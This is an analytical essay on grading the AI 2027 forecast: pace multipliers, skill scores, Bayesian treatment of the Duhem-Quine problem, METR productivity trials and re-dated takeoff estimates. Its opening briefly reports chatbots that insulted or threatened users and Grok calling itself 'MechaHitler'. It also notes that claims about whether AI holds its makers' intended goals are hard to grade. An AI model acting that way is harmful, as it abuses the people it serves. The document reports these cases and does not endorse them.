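Even careful wording can leave room for dispute. AI 2027 said that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as some in 2023 and 2024, when chatbots insulted or threatened people unprompted. A footnote excluded behaviour that users encouraged. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Users had only partly prompted Grok's behaviour, so the authors listed it as a possible counterexample without settling whether it was one.

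Claims about whether an AI has the goals its makers intended are even harder to grade. A commenter on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade them until something goes wrong. The scenario's ending depends heavily on these claims, but they are not part of the 65% figure.

### When authors grade themselves

The people who wrote AI 2027 also chose which predictions to grade, how to resolve them and how to weigh them. They know best what they meant, but they have a stake in the result.

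The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field that grades its own predictions, shows how much a success rate can depend on how partial hits are counted. Of ten predictions made in 2025, it recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20% if partial hits count for nothing and 70% if they count in full. The report tells readers to treat the partial grades "with appropriate suspicion". It publishes a reason for each verdict and never edits the predictions' original wording.

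A pace multiplier avoids the need for partial hits, but a scenario's authors can still change what they measure. In the August grading, the scenario's biggest error was on a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI. The authors wondered if they should have chosen another measure, because AI seemed to them far more prominent than a year before. A commenter replied that their impression came from people who follow AI closely. One of the authors agreed that a reader with no other evidence should trust the chosen measure over the authors' impressions.

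The same author also suggested that perhaps they should have left out public attention, since it doesn't speed up or slow down AI progress. That is a good argument, but it would have been more convincing in April 2025, before anyone knew that leaving it out would raise the grade.

Graders can reduce this problem by committing early. An outsider's scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 forecast by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, lists the conditions under which the grader would change the grades. Even so, forecasters can misjudge their own predictions. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of AI proofs, he decided that he had been wrong, then looked again and found the case more ambiguous than he had assumed.

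### What outsiders found

Outside graders do not have the authors' stake in the result, but they face the same choices. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in October 2025, concluded that the predictions for August had come true in September and were late by "weeks, not months". Commenters considered the error much larger. They pointed out that the scenario had appeared in April, only four or five months before August, so a one-month delay meant that progress was 20% to 25% slower than forecast. The two descriptions are compatible, because a month is a short delay but the same proportional error over two years would be about six months.

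They also argued about which results to count. AI 2027 had forecast a score of 65% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, up from 38%. By autumn the test's makers had replaced it with a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. The table compares the actual gain over six months with the forecast gain of 27 points over five months.

| Result used | Score | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Best system on the original test, as one commenter estimated it | 55.6% | 0.54 |
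| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the corrected test, 29 September | 61.4% | 0.72 |
| An agent built on GPT-5 on the corrected test, 3 October | 70% | 0.99 |

A grader who waited four days could thus have changed the verdict from a clear miss to on schedule. The correction didn't make the test consistently easier or harder, since one older model's score rose from 28% to 36% and another's fell from 38% to 31%. A commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027’s schedule* warned that OSWorld probably had serious grading problems. Epoch AI also reports that an update in July 2025 changed most of OSWorld's tasks and that a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web.

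A similar dispute arose over SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in September, but only by making many attempts at each problem and choosing the best. The post counted this score on the grounds that the benchmark measures ability regardless of cost. A critic doubted that it should count, and calculated that even if it did, progress was a third slower than forecast.

Eight months later, the commenter with the 53-claim tracker found that revenue and several benchmarks were on time or ahead. There was still no clear public demonstration that AI made AI research 1.5 times as fast, which the story had predicted for early 2026. Concerns about cyberattacks and the security of AI companies had become concrete before some of the abilities that were supposed to cause them appeared. A single multiplier cannot show that events happened in a different order than predicted, which may matter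 more to readers than the average delay.

### What a grade lacks without a baseline

A pace of 65% sounds like a mediocre result, but it is hard to judge without knowing how others would have done. Weather forecasters deal with this by comparing their errors with those of a simple rule, such as predicting that tomorrow will be like today. The comparison gives a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the simple rule)

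A perfect forecast scores 1. One that does no better than the rule scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score.

AI 2027's predictions for OpenAI's revenue and for SWE-bench Verified had very different skill. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $5.5 billion a year at the end of 2024. According to Epoch AI, forecasters at the time often assumed that AI revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have taken OpenAI to between $11 billion and $16.5 billion. AI 2027 forecast $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Its error was $2 billion, against $3.5 billion for the higher of the simple estimates, so its skill was about 0.43. On SWE-bench Verified, a forecast of no change would have missed the mid-2025 score by 2.5 points. AI 2027 missed it by 10.5, for a skill of −3.2. Nobody seriously expected scores to stand still, and AI 2027 drew on a few more months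 of revenue data than the simple rule uses. Still, AI 2027 did better than a simple forecast in one category and much worse than one in the other, a difference that is not visible in its average of 65%.

Rival forecasts make a better comparison. Epoch's study covers 421 people who answered a survey about what would happen in 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The last column below shows the pace calculation for their median forecasts, with revenue growth measured in doublings.

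| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is expert level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.5 |
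| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.15 |

The respondents and AI 2027 both overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and the level of public concern. On the other four benchmarks, progress matched or beat the median forecast. Much of AI 2027's poor benchmark grade may therefore reflect the choice of SWE-bench Verified, on which almost everyone was too optimistic.

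Revenue was the largest surprise. Respondents could give a range that they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. 87% of these ranges contained it for SWE-bench Verified, but only 58% did for revenue. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. Compared with the survey's forecasts, AI 2027's revenue forecast was very good, although the survey covered three companies together and the scenario covered one.

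Bolder forecasters did worse than either. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded a collection of public statements and found that most had overestimated progress. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and one enthusiast expected a new agent to replace half of all office jobs within six months. The sceptic Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no AI would manage more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year. Taylor warns that her collection is not a fair sample of opinion, because people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI.

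These comparisons are weak evidence of who is right about later years, because people who expect fast or slow progress may predict nearly the same 2025. In Epoch's study, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmarks about as well as people who expected them later. The later group scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). One sceptic who commented on *Checking in on AI-2027* said that his technical expectations hardly differed from the scenario's until the start of 2027.

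Another commenter there wished somebody had published a slower scenario with numbers for the same benchmarks, but nobody in the discussion knew of one. A play-money betting market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, does provide some rival odds for 2026. In late 2025 its traders gave a 70% chance that the leading company would earn $45 billion in 2026, and a 13% chance that China would nationalise AI research. AI 2027 gives no probability for its own version of the nationalisation, so nobody can work out how much better the traders did on it.

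## Which assumption does a failed prediction count against?

A pace multiplier measures how far a prediction missed, but it doesn't show which assumption behind the prediction was wrong. The lowest multiplier for 2025, 0.17 for uplift, could have two causes. AI's usefulness to researchers may be growing more slowly than AI 2027 assumed, which would cast doubt on its core claim about AI speeding up AI research. Or AI 2027 may have started from too high a figure but been right about the growth, in which case the scenario's main error is that its dates are some months too early.

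### Why logic cannot assign the blame

A core claim alone does not imply a dated prediction. To forecast an uplift of 1.7 by a certain date, a forecaster also needs auxiliary assumptions about the starting value, the growth rate and whether trials or surveys can measure uplift. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the core claim or at least one auxiliary assumption is false.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906 that a failed prediction doesn't show which of the assumptions behind it is wrong. Worrall's example is Newton's theory, which scientists test by comparing predicted positions of the planets with observed ones. To predict a position, they must also assume values for the masses of the Sun and planets, and assume that no unknown body is nearby. The philosopher W. V. Quine later wrote that observations test beliefs together, "as a corporate body". Gershman (2019)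 describes the resulting Duhem-Quine thesis as the claim that nobody can determine which assumption to blame.

Astronomers have been both right and wrong to blame an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they kept Newton's theory and dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, which led them to find Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist. The error was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's theory later explained Mercury's path. In both cases, the failed prediction alone could not show whether the theory or the assumption was wrong.

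### Dividing the blame with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule can go further than logic because it uses the probability of the miss under each combination of assumptions. The philosopher Jon Dorling applied it to Duhem's problem in 1979 and extended the analysis in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982).

Take an invented example. A reader gives a core claim, H, a probability of 0.6. The prediction also depends on an auxiliary assumption, A, which is independent of H. The reader judges the probability of a miss as follows:

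| | A true | A false |
|---|---|---|
| H true | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| H false | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Suppose that the reader was unsure of A and gave it a probability of 0.5. Then:

P(miss if H is true) = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.475

P(miss if H is false) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

The likelihood ratio is 0.86, so the miss lowers H only from 0.6 to 0.56. A drops from 0.5 to 0.11.

Now suppose the reader was 95% sure of A. The probability of the miss becomes 0.0925 if H is true and 0.235 if H is false, a ratio of 0.39. H falls to 0.37, while A falls only to 0.70. The miss counts strongly against the core claim only when the auxiliary assumption was well supported, because a doubtful assumption could easily explain the miss whether or not the core claim is true.

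The reader therefore has to judge assumption A by how well it was supported before the prediction failed. Authors who published a starting value with great confidence can't fairly say afterwards that it was always as likely to be wrong as right.

### What rival views expected

Dorling's main historical case concerns the Moon, whose motion seemed to be slowly speeding up. The mathematician Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained the effect, and astronomers counted this as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found an error in the calculation, so the theory no longer matched the observations. Astronomers gave up the assumption that influences such as tidal friction had too little effect on the Earth's rotation to matter, and hardly doubted Newton's theory.

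Dorling argues that this was rational. He supposes that a typical astronomer gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption about the Earth's rotation a probability of 0.6. The failed prediction lowers the probability of the theory only to 0.897, but it lowers that of the assumption to about 0.003.

The failed prediction hardly lowered the probability of Newton's theory because almost all its serious rivals also had trouble explaining the Moon's motion. Dorling estimates that only about 2% of the probability assigned to rival theories belonged to ones that could produce the observed effect without tides or anything similar. The theory's high starting probability mattered much less. Even if an astronomer started with a probability of 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary assumption, the theory would fall only to 0.56, while the assumption would fall to 0.07.

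In the invented example, the figure of 0.2 represents what rivals to the core claim expected. Changing it moves the blame:

| Probability of a miss if H is false and A is true | H and A after the miss, if A began at 0.5 | H and A after the miss, if A began at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (rivals find the miss just as surprising) | 0.60 and 0.05 | 0.60 and 0.51 |
| 0.2 (as before) | 0.56 and 0.11 | 0.37 and 0.70 |
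| 0.9 (rivals expected the miss) | 0.44 and 0.30 | 0.13 and 0.89 |

A failed prediction does not count against a scenario's core claim if rivals were as surprised as the scenario's supporters, however well supported the auxiliary assumption was. AI 2027's forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software problems, is close to this case. The forecast was too optimistic, but so were the respondents to Epoch AI's survey. Those who expected human-level machines soon forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who did not, so the miss gives little reason to prefer one view to the other.

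Dorling warns that this protection is rare in the social sciences, where a plausible rival theory usually predicts the result that the failed theory got wrong. He gives the example of Karl Marx, who expected workers' living standards to fall under capitalism. When they rose, Marxists needed a special explanation, but most rival theories did not. Much of AI 2027 concerns politics, markets and the habits of organisations, so its defenders will often be in the Marxists' position. For example, if companies adopt AI more slowly than the scenario predicts, its defenders will have to explain why, but sceptics who always expected slow adoption will not.

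A failed prediction can even support the core claim if the actual result was still less likely under rival claims. Dorling mentions a Marx who correctly predicts an unlikely revolution and gets only the date wrong. Suppose that AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2028, a year later than in AI 2027. Beforehand, a reader gave the core claim a probability of 0.6 and the assumptions behind the date 0.5. The reader gave a one-year delay a 30% chance if the core claim was true and the dating assumptions were false, no chance if both were true, and a 5% chance if the core claim was false. The likelihood ratio is (0.5 × 0.3) / 0.05 = 3, so the late arrival raises the probability of the core claim from 0.6 to 0.82.

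### What philosophers dispute

Michael Strevens proposed a simpler rule in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001). He wanted to isolate the part of a miss's effect that comes purely from learning that the core claim and the auxiliary assumption cannot both be true. For independent assumptions, his rule is:

new P(H) = P(H) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H) × P(A))

Strevens's rule needs only two probabilities, so a reader does not have to estimate what rival views would have predicted. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited* (2005) that this simplification is much stronger than it looks. In the invented example, with H at 0.6 and A at 0.5, the rule lowers H to 0.43, while the full calculation lowers it to 0.56. The rule puts too much of the blame on H because it ignores how much more likely a miss is when A is false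 than when only H is false. For a scenario, that difference in likelihood is often the most useful information. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, which compares the two approaches, also prefers Dorling's.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that Bayesian reconstructions fail to settle which hypothesis scientists ought to blame. Two readers who gave an assumption prior probabilities of 0.5 and 0.95 will divide the blame differently, and Bayes' rule does not determine which of them was right. Mayo wants scientists to test the auxiliary assumptions separately. Hartmann (2024) defends Bayesian methods but doubts that Dorling's Bayesian solution would have impressed Imre Lakatos, the philosopher whose work on defending theories shaped much of this debate.

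Mayo's advice is practical for scenario forecasts because their auxiliary assumptions are often easier to measure than their core claims. The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumption is worth testing. In the case of uplift, METR had already tested one of the assumptions.

### Testing the starting value of uplift

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's randomised trial with 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the tasks were fixed before the coin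 flip, programmers could not make AI look better by splitting one task into several.

Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to save time and still believed afterwards that it had. Experts in economics and machine learning had also forecast large savings. In the table, uplift is the time taken without AI divided by the time taken with it.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Uplift |
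|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

These programmers knew their code unusually well, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues therefore caution that AI may well be useful in other settings.

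METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that with AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks (an uplift of 1.22) and the new ones took 4% less (1.04). The 95% intervals for the change in task time were −38% to +9% for the returning group and −15% to +9% for the new one, so both included no effect.

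METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble reporting how long a single task took.

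The first trial tested the AI tools of February to June 2025, when the story begins, so it was evidence about the starting value, which AI Futures Project lowered. Its single low reading was about equally likely whether uplift was growing quickly or slowly from a low base, so it provided almost no evidence about the growth rate (its likelihood ratio was close to 1).

The trial also undermined users' impressions, which might have supported a high starting value. Programmers thought that AI had shortened their work by a fifth when it had lengthened it by about that much, so anyone who relied on their impressions would have set the starting value too high.

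It matters a great deal which of the two assumptions was wrong. Suppose that the part of uplift above 1 doubles every six months. Growing from an uplift of 1.25 to 9 takes five doublings:

| Starting uplift | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Time to reach an uplift of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.125 | 6 months | 36 months |
| 1.25 | 12 months | 60 months |

Halving the starting advantage delays the result by six months, but halving the growth rate delays it by two and a half years. Forecasters who want to keep their dates therefore have a reason to prefer correcting the starting advantage.

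The measured uplift of 0.84 cannot be the starting value of this curve, because the curve doubles the part of the uplift above 1, and here that part would be negative. Forecasters have to treat the result as a sign that uplift was low and then judge how far it applies to engineers at AI companies. That judgement is another auxiliary assumption, which the trial did not test. Other evidence suggests a higher uplift, such as a survey of Anthropic's technical staff in which the median answer was that AI made their coding twice as fast. AI Futures Project thinks this still implies much less than a doubling in the speed of AI software research as a whole, because experiments also need computing power. In the comments below the grading, a reader pointed out that the individual speedups reported in one Anthropic document ranged from 30% to 700%.

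### What would have counted against the growth rate

Only comparable measurements at two or more dates could have shown that uplift was growing too slowly. The closest data to this come from the programmers who took part in both trials. Their measured uplift rose from 0.84 to 1.22, which is consistent with growing uplift, but there were only ten of them, and the intervals for the two trials overlap.

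Even a flat result would have been weak evidence against growth, because the loss of the programmers and tasks that benefited most from AI could have explained it. Growing enthusiasm for AI makes this loss worse, so a trial of this design becomes less able to detect growth as growth continues. METR is considering fixed tasks and shorter, better-paid experiments. If the same programmers did similar tasks a year apart, with few refusals, and their uplift hardly changed, a low starting value could not explain the result.

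Surveys avoid the refusals but depend on impressions. In May, METR (2026) reported that respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. They expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. If these answers are accurate, the gain above 1 grew from 0.3 to 1 in a year, which means it doubled about every seven months. At the pace respondents expect for the next year, it would take about 20 months to double. If respondents exaggerated equally each year, the levels would be more distorted than the growth. But they gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later, and value is not the same as speed. METR also suspects that the highest answers are overstated, and its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group.

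Another test is whether the forecast's delay changes over time. If only the starting value was wrong, uplift should stay a fixed number of months behind the scenario. Estimated uplift at the end of 2025 roughly matched what AI 2027 had assumed for that spring, a delay of about eight months. AI 2027 has AI software research running at 1.9 times its normal speed by the end of 2026, so with a fixed delay the corrected forecast would reach that level around August 2027. If uplift grew at half the expected rate during 2026, the delay would widen to about 14 months by the end of that year. When the forecasters graded the scenario again in August, uplift was still much further behind than most other measures. They attributed this partly to the lower starting value, so the grade alone cannot show whether the delay was widening.

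### Telling a repair from an excuse

Forecasters can protect any core claim forever by blaming a different auxiliary assumption after each miss. Lakatos proposed a way to tell whether they are learning anything. He described a line of research as having a hard core, which its supporters protect, and a belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they change when predictions fail. A change is progressive if the revised theory predicts something new and researchers then find it. If the changes only explain known failures, the research is degenerating.

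Proposing Neptune was progressive because astronomers calculated where to look for a new planet and found one. Proposing Vulcan also led to a new prediction, but nobody found the planet. A repair therefore needs to make a new prediction and have some success with it. Gershman uses Neptune to show that inventing an assumption to save a theory is not a mistake in itself.

Bayes' rule explains why the new prediction should be precise. Dorling shows that precision hardly affects how much a failed prediction counts against each assumption, but it matters a lot when a prediction succeeds. If a result is certain under the repaired theory but has a 1-in-20 chance under its rivals, observing that result multiplies the odds on the theory by 20.

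Lowering the starting value of uplift is a fairly good repair. Independent researchers had measured uplift in the relevant period, so the forecasters did not invent the low value to avoid revising the growth rate. If the growth rate is unchanged, the lower starting value also implies a fixed delay, which later measurements can contradict. The rise in uplift in the second METR trial is in the right direction, but it is only modest support for the repair because most people expected AI tools to improve, including many who doubt that a takeoff is coming.

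A worse repair would be to say that no one has publicly shown AI making AI research 1.5 times as fast because companies are keeping their better AI secret. Secrecy is plausible, and AI 2027 describes it, but it could explain any missing ability equally well at any date. The explanation becomes useful if its defenders commit to something that secrecy should produce, such as the company releasing its internal model within six months and measured uplift jumping when it does. If the jump does not come and they extend the deadline, they should also lower their confidence in the core claim.

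According to Mayo's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), Lakatos conceded that his test has a weakness, because supporters can defend any hard core "progressively". A clever forecaster can attach a safe new prediction to almost any excuse. Successful predictions therefore count most when they depend on the part that the repair was meant to protect.

### Drawing a dependency graph

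A dependency graph shows which predictions rest on which assumptions before any prediction fails. Each claim or assumption is a box, and an arrow runs from each assumption to the claims that depend on it. The reader starts with a dated prediction, adds a box for each thing that must be true for it to hold, and does the same for each new box until reaching assumptions that nothing else in the story supports. Measurements need boxes too, because a trial can make a true claim look false.

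Here is a small part of such a graph for AI 2027, written as a table:

| Box | Arrows from |
|---|---|
| AI ability at the end of 2025 | Computing power; better algorithms |
| Coding uplift at the end of 2025 | Uplift in early 2025; AI ability; how well programmers turn that ability into faster work |
| Speed of AI research in 2026 | Coding uplift; the share of research that is coding; computing power for experiments |
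| AI ability at the end of 2026 | Computing power; speed of AI research in 2026 |
| Uplift measured in a trial | Actual uplift; how closely the trial's programmers and tasks match those of AI companies |

Dating each item keeps the graph from containing loops. AI speeds up research and research improves AI, but AI ability in 2025 affects research in 2026, which affects later ability. It also helps to write a rough probability and the date beside each basic assumption, so that nobody can adjust the probability after a prediction fails.

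When a prediction fails, the reader follows the graph's arrows backwards from it and looks for other predictions that depend on the same boxes. The low grade for uplift could come from the starting value, AI ability, the conversion of ability into faster work, or the measurements. Computing power was mostly on pace, and so was the time horizon on the more favorable of its two grades, which makes a general shortfall in AI ability less likely. One reader of the grading found it odd that uplift had fallen so far behind when the time horizon had not. The two main explanations in the graph are that the starting value was too high and that AI ability converted poorly into faster work. The second would threaten the core claim, because highly capable AI would then speed up research less than the scenario assumes.

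A second measurement can help show which assumption is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a reader gives the assumed growth rate a 70% chance of being right and the assumed starting value a 50% chance. Uplift then misses its forecast level. A miss had a 10% chance if both assumptions were right and a 90% chance otherwise. Next, the reader learns how much uplift has increased since an earlier date. An increase as large as forecast has an 80% chance if the growth rate is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong, whatever the starting value.

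| Evidence so far | Growth rate is right | Starting value is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| The level misses | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| The level misses, but the increase is as forecast | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| The level misses, and the increase falls short | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The increase depends only on the growth rate, but observing it also changes the probability that the assumed starting value is correct. When a failed prediction has cast doubt on both assumptions, evidence for one makes the other less probable, an effect statisticians call explaining away. Real evidence about the growth of uplift is much weaker than in this example, so the two probabilities should change less.

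The reader then checks which later predictions depend on the assumption that has lost support. AI 2027 predicted that China would pool its AI companies in mid-2026, and the forecasters believe that this did not happen. AI ability was close enough to schedule that the forecast was more likely wrong about how China's leaders would react to it. The theft of Agent-2 in February 2027 and the pressure on the committee that votes to keep using Agent-4 both depend partly on that reaction, so both become less likely. The failed prediction is no reason to change the date for the arrival of a superhuman coder, which does not depend on Chinese politics.

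## How far should the dates move when progress is off pace?

How far a scenario's remaining dates should move when its events run late depends mainly on whether the cause of the delay will last. AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, by its authors' grading. If the cause has gone away, the takeoff starts three months later than in the scenario. If it persists, the takeoff starts eleven months later and lasts 1.5 times as long.

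### Delay, speed and level

Suppose that a story places an event s months after publication. T months have now passed and events have moved at a pace p, so the world has got as far as the story does in pT months. If progress continues at a pace q, the event arrives after this many months:

t = T + (s − pT) / q

A one-time delay means that the pace returns to 1. Every remaining date then moves by the same amount:

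t = s + (1 − p)T

A lasting change of speed means that q stays equal to p. Dates then move in proportion to their distance from publication, so late events slip the most:

t = s / p

A third repair corrects the starting level. If a quantity doubles every d months but began lower than the story assumed, it reaches each later level late by:

delay = d × log₂(assumed start / actual start)

A start at half the assumed level delays the dates by one doubling time, and a start at a quarter delays them by two. For coding uplift, the formula applies to the part above 1. This delay exists from the day of publication. It stays the same size only if the doubling time is constant, in which case it moves the dates as a one-time delay would.

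After a one-time delay, the average pace since publication keeps rising even if the current speed is steady. If progress runs at 0.65 of the forecast speed for nine months and at full speed afterwards, the average is 0.65 after nine months, 0.83 after 18 and 0.88 after 27. A grader has to compare the averages at two dates to find the current speed. Kokotajlo's estimate of 0.75 in August 2026, combined with 0.65 at the end of 2025, would imply a pace of nearly 0.9 between those dates. This is only a rough estimate because the two gradings covered different predictions.

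The repairs also affect a forecaster's uncertainty differently. If an interval runs from 12 to 60 months after publication, a three-month delay moves it to 15 to 63 months, but a lasting pace of 0.65 stretches it to 18 to 92. So a forecaster who decides that progress is slower should usually also become less sure of the date. AI Futures Project told a reader that it might become less confident if AI seemed further away, because the probability would spread over more years.

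### Re-dating AI 2027's takeoff

AI 2027 came out in early April 2025. Its takeoff spans 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. The table applies the formulas to those two figures.

| Assumption | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| The story's own pace | Month 21 (January 2027) | Month 33 (around the end of 2027) |
| 0.65 for nine months, then full pace | Month 24 (April 2027) | Month 36 (April 2028) |
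| 0.75 throughout | Month 28 (August 2027) | Month 44 (December 2028) |
| 0.65 throughout | Month 32 (December 2027) | Month 51 (mid-2029) |
| 0.60 throughout | Month 35 (March 2028) | Month 55 (November 2029) |

If progress stays at 65% of the scenario's pace, the table's result matches the range of late 2027 to mid-2029 that AI Futures Project published in February 2026. The table also fits the August calculation by Lifland and colleagues, which put the Automated Coder in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

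They fit less well if the date being rescaled is March 2027, when the story's superhuman coder appears. That is month 23, which becomes October 2027 at a pace of 0.75 and June 2028 at 0.60. The authors seem to have used a date around January instead, perhaps because the Automated Coder is a slightly easier milestone. Rescaling enlarges any difference in the choice of original date.

The authors did not simply adopt the rescaled dates. In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the Automated Coder only one month earlier to account for the 75% pace, because his other methods already gave similar dates.

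### Slower growth in computing power and staff

Dividing the time until each date by 0.65 assumes that the inputs to AI research will keep growing as they did in 2025. AI Futures Project expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years. To account for this, it first set its newer simulation, the AI Futures Model, so that the takeoff ran from late 2027 to mid-2029 without a slowdown in these inputs. Adding the slowdown moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

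The start moved by about half a year and the end by about a year, because more of the slow period comes before later events. For example, if progress ran at normal speed until month 24 and at 80% of that speed afterwards, an event due in month 32 would arrive in month 34, but one due in month 51 would arrive in about month 58.

An adjustment like this can count the same slowdown twice. If 2025 had been slow because companies were short of computing power, the 0.65 figure would already include part of that effect. But the authors graded computing power as mostly on pace. The larger uncertainty is about the end date, because the simulation leaves out the possibility of AI speeding up computer hardware design, which would shorten the takeoff.

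### When the doubling time shrinks

Uniform rescaling works well for exponential growth, in which each doubling takes equally long. If a forecast has an ability doubling every 4.5 months but it actually doubles every 6.9 months, progress stays at 0.65 times the forecast pace from the first doubling to the twentieth.

In AI 2027, progress speeds up further progress, so later doublings take less time than earlier ones. Growth is then superexponential (faster than exponential), and the early pace is a much weaker guide to the later pace than it would be under exponential growth. The next table starts from a forecast in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and compares it with three ways events could differ.

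| What happens | Two doublings | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 8.6 months | 29.3 months | 39.5 months |
| First doubling takes 6.9 months, each later one 10% less | 13.2 (pace 0.65) | 45.1 (0.65) | 60.8 (0.65) |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 9.0 (0.95) | 45.0 (0.65) | 90.0 (0.44) |
| First doubling takes 6.9 months, each later one 20% less | 12.5 (0.69) | 30.9 (0.95) | 34.2 (1.16) |

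Rescaling the dates is exact only if every doubling takes longer than forecast by the same proportion. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, a grader who checks after two of them will find events almost on schedule, even though the twentieth will arrive more than four years late. If the first doubling is slow but each later one is 20% shorter than the one before, the grader will find a serious delay at first, but it will almost disappear by the tenth doubling.

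The time horizon shows how this can mislead a grader of the real scenario. It scored 0.66 against the authors' faulty graph and 1.04 against a typical run of their model. The graph's curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's, but AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) reports that the two reached a similar point by the start of 2027. Someone who rescaled the graph's dates by 0.66 would have postponed the superhuman coder by about a year, although the model's path gave no reason to postpone it.

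In the story, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in August 2027, 28 months after publication. If progress stayed at 0.65 times the story's pace, it would arrive around November 2028, and at 0.75 times, around May 2028. But the pace may have changed, since METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed since October 2025. In August 2026, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that it would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down.

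According to their revision, the slow pace of 2025 did not last, but the revision is a new forecast and nobody has yet built the researcher. METR's estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the rate before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence METR could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

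*Quickly, There's No Time*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, accepts that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz points out that small changes in acceleration can change the dates dramatically. He reports that Kokotajlo had earlier given only about a 4% chance to a speedup like the one METR found. A single pace multiplier can't represent such a speedup because it holds the future speed fixed.

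### titotal's critique of the timeline model

The dispute over how quickly doublings shorten began soon after AI 2027 appeared. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal criticized the simulation behind the timeline forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal objected to the shape of the simulation's main curve, its response to a different starting value and its poor fit to past data.

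The time-horizon version of the model gave roughly 40% to 45% of its weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The authors had described the curve in words, and titotal worked out the equation. If H₀ is the starting horizon, d the first doubling time and α the proportion by which each doubling shortens, the horizon after t months is:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/d)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

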